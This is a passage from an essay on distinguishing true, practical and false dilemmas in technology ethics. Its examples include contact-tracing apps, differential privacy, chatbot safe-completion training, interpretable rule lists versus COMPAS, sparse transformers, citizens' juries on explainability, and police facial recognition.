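The limit matters less when few questions are asked. Dwork and Nissim point out in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that as databases grow, it becomes realistic to ask far fewer questions than there are people in them. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) adds that many different databases may fit the same published statistics, so that an attacker cannot tell which one is real. A health service that wants a few hundred statistics about a million patients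 can probably have both accuracy and privacy. If it wants to answer unlimited questions precisely and keep every record secret, it faces a true dilemma between accuracy and privacy.

### False dilemmas

A false dilemma usually appears in an argument like this: either the government tracks everyone's contacts or the epidemic spreads; the government must not let the epidemic spread; so it must track everyone's contacts. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the "either/or" premise is wrong if there is another way to slow the epidemic.

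In *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021) criticise this kind of reasoning about "health versus privacy". They count a dilemma as false if the either/or premise is untrue or if nobody has given evidence for it. If the premise is untrue, another option exists, but a premise that is only unsupported may still turn out to be true, and people should look for other options before deciding.

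For contact-tracing apps, another option did become available. Several governments planned apps that would collect data centrally, and Norway, Lithuania and Germany abandoned theirs over privacy. The United Kingdom tried to combine contact tracing, epidemic tracking and symptom checking in one app, but ran into problems with data security and low effectiveness. Apple and Google then updated their phone operating systems to support a decentralised design. Phones near each other exchange random codes over Bluetooth. If a user tests positive, the system publishes the codes their phone sent, and other phones check whether they received any of them. Users learn they have been near an infected person without any central authority needing a record of who met whom.

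Ishmaev and colleagues report that these apps were notably more successful than the others at attracting users in Europe. High uptake suggests that people accepted the design, but it does not show how many infections the apps prevented, since some users may have ignored the warnings. Governments had also wanted the apps to give researchers data about how the epidemic was spreading, and this design provided much less of it. The choice between warnings and privacy was a false dilemma once the new design existed, but collecting detailed data for researchers still required giving up some privacy.

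Companies that build chatbots faced a similar choice. They had usually trained models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, which works badly when the same question could come from a worried parent or a poisoner. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI described a training method based on the safety of the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. The method penalises unsafe answers by severity and rewards helpful ones, even if they help only indirectly. For example, a model asked about toxic fumes from cleaning products could explain which products not to mix without giving instructions for producing the gas.

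OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI also found benefits in controlled experiments. Some conflict remains, because a chemist with a good reason to want the full details still will not get them. Some researchers also still use refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests a model refuses, but adds explanations and safer alternatives to the refusals.

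### Where the two categories overlap

In the Nuffield Foundation roadmap, a conflict can be a dilemma in practice because time or money is short, but it is a false dilemma if people could spend more of either or wait. A hospital that could wait for better privacy technology therefore faces both. By this standard, almost any dilemma in practice is also a false one unless something forces people to act at once.

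A cleaner way to divide these cases is by whether an option that serves both values exists now, could be built, or could not be built. In a false dilemma, the option already exists. For example, a hospital can publish a few statistics while protecting patients' privacy. In a dilemma in practice, the option could be built, as may be true of a private language model as accurate as its rivals. In a true dilemma, nobody could build it. A conflict can also move between categories. Contact tracing by phone was a dilemma in practice until Apple and Google changed their software, which made a private version available.

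Waiting is then a way to deal with a dilemma in practice, but it delays the technology's benefits. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the thresholds. If a hospital needs better diagnosis within the next five years, it can wait two years for safer technology and still meet both thresholds. If patients are dying of a disease that the technology would detect today, waiting does not meet the threshold for health.

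### Deploying or waiting

The people harmed by deploying a technology early are often not the people harmed by waiting. If a hospital shares records before it can protect them properly, the patients in those records bear the risk. If it waits, the harm falls on patients whose illnesses doctors miss in the meantime. In another of the Nuffield Foundation roadmap's examples, a health algorithm improves results overall but makes them worse for a minority, because good data on that group are hard to get. Deploying it now harms the minority, while waiting for better data delays the benefit to everyone else. The managers and companies that make the decision may belong to none of these groups.

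Both choices can do permanent harm. A hospital cannot take back a leaked record, and a delayed diagnosis may come too late. But deployment also makes it harder to change course. Ishmaev and colleagues warn that authorities may use data for purposes they did not announce, and may keep emergency surveillance after the emergency ends. They add that collecting private data is far cheaper and easier than anonymising it properly. An organisation with a working system may therefore see little reason to pay for a more private one.

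The quick option does not always deliver its benefits sooner. Some of the governments that chose central data collection abandoned their apps and lost the time they had spent on them. They could also have put more effort into manual contact tracing and testing while waiting for an app, since neither needed new software.

The roadmap's compromise is to deploy now and keep researching. This makes sense when people would die because of a delay and the harm from deployment is limited, but the research needs its own funding and a deadline, because the organisation that profits from the current system may have no incentive to replace it. Marcus's principle supports the same conclusion, since a hospital that was right to put diagnosis first this year still has a duty to make that choice unnecessary.

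### The limits of innovation

An invention can serve one value better and another worse. Van den Hoven and colleagues give the example of modern farming, which produces more grain per hectare than before but less per unit of energy. Judged by land use alone, this would be pure progress. A similar problem arises when differential privacy protects personal data but makes a language model less truthful. Van den Hoven and colleagues therefore set a demanding standard, claiming moral progress only where technology serves every relevant value better.

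Technology can also distract people from a problem's social causes. World hunger may have more to do with the distribution of food, income and land than with how much food farmers can grow. During the pandemic, as Ishmaev and colleagues point out, some governments faced harder choices because they had cut health budgets years earlier, and a better app would have done little about a shortage of hospital beds.

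New options can also create new conflicts. Nuclear power reduces greenhouse gas emissions but leaves radioactive waste for future generations. Prenatal tests can tell parents that a child is likely to have a disease, and the parents may then have to decide whether to end the pregnancy. Van den Hoven and colleagues themselves wonder whether developing such tests is compatible with Marcus's principle, since they create a dilemma parents did not have before.

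An invention that removes a conflict can also make life more demanding. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, observe that cars and public transport let someone attend two friends' parties in one evening, but also take away the excuse for missing one. Mobile phones similarly took away an excuse from people who preferred to be unreachable when they were out. A baby monitor gives parents one less reason to decline the neighbours' invitation.

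## Deciding which kind a conflict is

Whittlestone and colleagues leave it to researchers to work out whether a conflict is a true, practical or false dilemma, partly by clarifying concepts but largely by gathering evidence. Some answers need much more evidence than others.

### The uneven burden of evidence

A researcher can show that two values are compatible by finding just one option that delivers both, but showing that they are incompatible requires ruling out every option, including those nobody has invented. Experiments can't do this because they test only existing methods. It takes an impossibility result, such as the ones for fairness measures and for databases that answer too many questions, and each result covers only the definitions it assumes.

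A long failure to find a solution doesn't show whether a conflict is a true dilemma. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. He gave decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions, an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that he was grading CART, a tree-building program he had helped create in 1984. CART uses rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree overall. Breiman concluded from the failure of this one method that no good tree existed, but newer programs can find small, accurate trees within minutes, even for large datasets.

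In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that many of the ethical dilemmas facing language models are irreducible, partly because centuries of moral philosophy have produced no agreed answers. But philosophers can disagree about which option is best even when some option would serve both values. One of the paper's examples is a city council that can't afford to both upgrade a hospital and clean up a river. A bigger budget would pay for both, so this is a practical dilemma.

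If many teams have tried different approaches for decades without resolving a conflict, a solution next year is less likely than if nobody had looked. That should affect how long people are willing to wait, but it doesn't make the conflict a true dilemma.

Whether a proposed solution works also depends on how terms such as "explanation" are defined. One popular way to explain an opaque model is to build a simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the simpler model may work quite differently from the original. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, used a simple model that included race, but race may affect COMPAS itself only through age and criminal record. A defendant who wants to know how COMPAS produced a score does not learn that from a model that imitates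 its outputs.

### A procedure for classifying a conflict

The roadmap gives no procedure for classifying conflicts, but its definitions suggest one when combined with the idea of thresholds from Van den Hoven and colleagues:

1. Name the values in conflict and the people who hold them.
2. Define each value precisely enough to check whether an option delivers it, and set a threshold.
3. State what is fixed, such as the technology, budget, deadline or law.
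4. List the options, including delay and not using the technology at all.
5. If no option meets every threshold, look for a proof that none could, or for measurements of how much of one value people now lose by gaining more of the other.
6. Record the verdict with its date, definitions and constraints, because a new technology or a bigger budget could change it.

The conflict is a false dilemma if an existing option meets every threshold. It is a dilemma in practice if no existing option does, but there is good reason to think someone could build one that would. It is a true dilemma, under the definitions used, if a proof shows that no possible option can meet every threshold. Often the evidence will support none of these verdicts, and the right answer is that nobody knows yet. The roadmap has no name for this answer, so people may be tempted to pick one of the three kinds too early.

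*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a training framework that covers some of the same material. Engineers, ethics reviewers, policymakers and students identify the ethical issues in a project, connect them to standard requirements such as privacy and accountability, and choose practical measures. They then look for tensions, such as audit logs that make an organisation more accountable but can put privacy at risk. If a measure seriously undermines another requirement, participants look for an alternative, preferably one that serves several requirements at once. Where a conflict remains, they explain which requirement they put first and why.

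This order makes sense, because participants look for a way out before they give anything up. But the framework includes no step for checking whether a remaining conflict is unavoidable or whether participants ran out of ideas. The practical exercise lasts 90 minutes, and groups discuss tensions only if they have time left. The framework's short dilemma exercises also start from the premise that participants can't satisfy every requirement. In one, someone tells a chatbot that they are panicking but wants the conversation kept private, and participants discuss whether the chatbot should alert another person. A group that listed more options might suggest that the chatbot offer a helpline number or ask the user whom to contact.

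### Accuracy and intelligibility in tables of data

The roadmap called the conflict between accuracy and transparency a dilemma in practice, and cited a 2018 paper by Adel and colleagues as a sign that researchers were starting to make models more transparent without making them less accurate. It also gave the hypothetical example of Britain's health department writing guidelines on how interpretable medical algorithms must be. Officials would need to know which models could do each job, how well people could understand them, and how much accuracy they would lose by using each one. The answers might differ between reading scans and scheduling appointments.

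Rudin thinks the conflict is largely a myth for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. Rudin compares it with a model that has only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person:

- is male and aged 18 to 20;
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences; or
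- has more than three prior offences.

A program called CORELS found these rules by looking for the list that minimises:

**share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules**

Lambda (λ) is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.005, a rule must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), rule lists made this way were correct for 66.5% of the people they were tested on, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. That difference is too small to matter, since each figure varied by almost two points between test groups.

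Courts could therefore have had the same accuracy without a secret tool. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether accuracy requires complexity, because COMPAS is opaque mainly for commercial reasons. Rudin notes that experts designed it without standard machine learning, and that people could probably understand it if its owner published it. But Rudin also cites studies in which simple machine-learning models predicted reoffending about as well as complex ones. The simple rules did not solve the fairness problem, because they wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones, as COMPAS did.

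Intelligible models can even be more accurate in practice. Rudin calculates that if staff get 1% of the COMPAS entries wrong, more than half of all defendants will have at least one mistake on their form. Rudin also worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, where the results of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Models that people could understand helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

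Later research explains why simple models often do so well. When an outcome depends heavily on chance, no model can predict it very accurately, and many different models do about equally well. Statisticians call this abundance of equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, at least one of the good models will be simple. Roughly, a simple model can come close to many complicated ones, so if every model close to a good complicated one is also good, the simple model is good too.

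*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova et al., 2023) adds that analysts may be able to infer that such a model exists before they find it. Evidence that one exists can show that a conflict is not a true dilemma, even when nobody has a solution yet.

Newer opaque models are a harder test for Rudin's view. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that researchers train in advance and then apply to new tables of data. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, an older method that combines many decision trees. Results on medical data are mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than boosted trees on diabetes data (0.842 to 0.828) but lower on a large set of intensive-care records (0.759 to 0.792). Boosted trees are also hard to understand, so these comparisons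 do not show how well a one-page model would have done.

In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the final layer of tabular foundation models so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in earlier cases. On 55 datasets, the new versions performed about as well as existing models. A doctor could see which past patients most influenced a prediction, but not why the rest of the network rated them as similar.

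The choice between accuracy and intelligibility looks like a false dilemma for predicting reoffending, and probably for many other decisions based on noisy tabular data. But a few percentage points of accuracy could matter in medicine, so hospitals should measure the difference between simple and complex models on their own data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and adding complexity gradually. It cites a finding that simple models often have more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, which might be enough for planning clinics but not for diagnosing cancer.

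### Large neural networks

Rudin's argument is weaker for images and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so chance has little to do with the right answer, and complex models have a big advantage.

Some networks are both accurate and partly intelligible. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes image-recognition networks that base their predictions on earlier examples and are as accurate as unrestricted ones. Other networks first identify concepts that people can name, then use only those concepts to make a prediction. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this often reduces accuracy, because the chosen concepts may leave out useful information. Hybrid designs lose less accuracy because they also use other information, but people may not be able to interpret that information.

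In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI measured the conflict in small language models. They trained the models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the numbers that connect a network's parts, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

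One task was to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. Gao and colleagues could explain the whole mechanism. One part of the network records whether the opening mark is single or double, and another retrieves that record and copies it. In a task about nested lists, the model tracked brackets by averaging over all the text so far. They correctly predicted that a very long list would cause it to make mistakes. Very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

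Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser made it easier to understand but less capable. Making the whole network larger, with the same number of nonzero weights, improved both, so the conflict is not fixed, at least for small models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers think this method is unlikely ever to produce one of the most capable models. They also suggest that advanced models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. A proof of that would show that the conflict is a true dilemma for those tasks.

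*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain many of the remaining weights in sparse models one by one, which they cannot do for ordinary models. Anthropic has trained its Claude models to translate their internal states into readable text. But in their November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues say that understanding has fallen behind what models can do, and that the gap may widen as models grow.

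Whether the conflict is a true dilemma or a practical one depends on how much of a model people need to understand. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious research, which aims at a complete account of how a model works, from pragmatic research on particular safety problems. For limited purposes, such as checking one kind of behaviour, the conflict is probably a practical dilemma that researchers are already reducing. Nobody yet knows whether people could fully understand a model as capable as today's best.

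### The citizens' juries

Members of the public have considered what to do if accuracy and explanation do conflict. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, whom the organisers chose to resemble the population of England, and lasted five days. The jurors heard from experts, questioned them and discussed four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice case about the risk of reoffending. For each, they voted for one of three systems:

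| System | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full explanation, less accurate than human experts | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: partial explanation, as accurate as experts | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: no explanation, more accurate than experts | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, most jurors thought saving lives was more important than explaining decisions. In the other cases, they wanted people to be able to learn from a decision, and they worried more about biased data. The recruitment result is less reliable than it looks, because the Manchester jurors divided equally between the three systems while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B. The witnesses also differed, since a patient waiting for a kidney spoke about transplants, but agency staff, not job applicants, spoke about recruitment.

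The juries could not have found the conflict to be a false dilemma, because no system on offer was both fully explained and highly accurate. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to give jurors clear choices, not to match real systems. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a trade-off, and that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones. In the criminal justice case, 15 of the 36 jurors gave up accuracy for a full explanation, although the three-rule model suggests that a court might not have to.

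*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* has the same limitation. Its participants read that more accurate AI is often less explainable, then used a slider to choose between accuracy and explainability. By contrast, a survey of 170 physicians did not ask them to give up any accuracy, and 88% preferred explainable AI.

The votes are still useful evidence of what people would put first if they had to choose, but not of whether they have to. A future jury could start with the best simple model available for each case and its measured accuracy, then vote on a trade-off only if there was one.

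### Two ways to be wrong

Wrongly calling a conflict a true dilemma can excuse a needless loss, as with the company in the roadmap that gives up privacy without studying the alternatives. The mistake can also be hard to correct. Rudin says many researchers don't try to build interpretable models because they believe the models would be less accurate, so they never find out whether that is true.

Sellers of opaque tools benefit from this belief, since nobody would pay much for three rules about age and prior offences. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are. Its advantage is that people who claim a trade-off would have to provide evidence for it. But a company could put little effort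 into the interpretable model, so outsiders would need enough data to build their own.

Rudin builds interpretable models, so she also has a stake in this debate, but a working model that anyone can test is good evidence no matter who made it.

The opposite mistake is to treat a true dilemma as a technical problem. People then wait for engineers to settle a political choice. Ferdman and Ratti (2024) make a related argument in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*: how self-driving cars should behave is partly a decision for society to make through its institutions, and not only a moral question for individual engineers.

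Van den Hoven and colleagues give smart CCTV as an example of technology that can reconcile security with privacy, by limiting who can see personal information and when. This is plausible if privacy means control over stored footage, because software can blur faces, restrict access and delete recordings.

Live facial recognition, which British police use on public streets, shows the limits of this solution. The system compares the faces of passers-by with a list of people the police are looking for. Police can immediately delete the data of everyone who does not match, which protects privacy in the sense of control over stored information. But some people also value being able to walk through a town without the authorities checking who they are. Faster deletion and better accuracy can't give them that, because the system has to check every face to find the wanted ones. Under this definition,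 the conflict between scanning a crowd for wanted people and leaving everyone else unchecked is a true dilemma.

The wider conflict between security and privacy may still be avoidable. If ordinary police work would catch the same people, a town could have both without the cameras. Counting the arrests that follow a facial recognition match can't show whether it would, because some of those people might have been caught anyway. Engineers can't decide who belongs on the watchlist, or how many wrongful stops are acceptable.

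Police forces and their suppliers benefit if the public thinks the conflict is solvable, because they can install cameras now and promise better safeguards later. Opponents of the cameras benefit if people call it a true dilemma, since no safeguard would then be enough. A government that doesn't want to pay for research into alternatives may also prefer to call a conflict unavoidable. It is therefore reasonable to ask anyone who promises a technical solution when it will be ready, and to decide in advance what will happen to the cameras if it is late.
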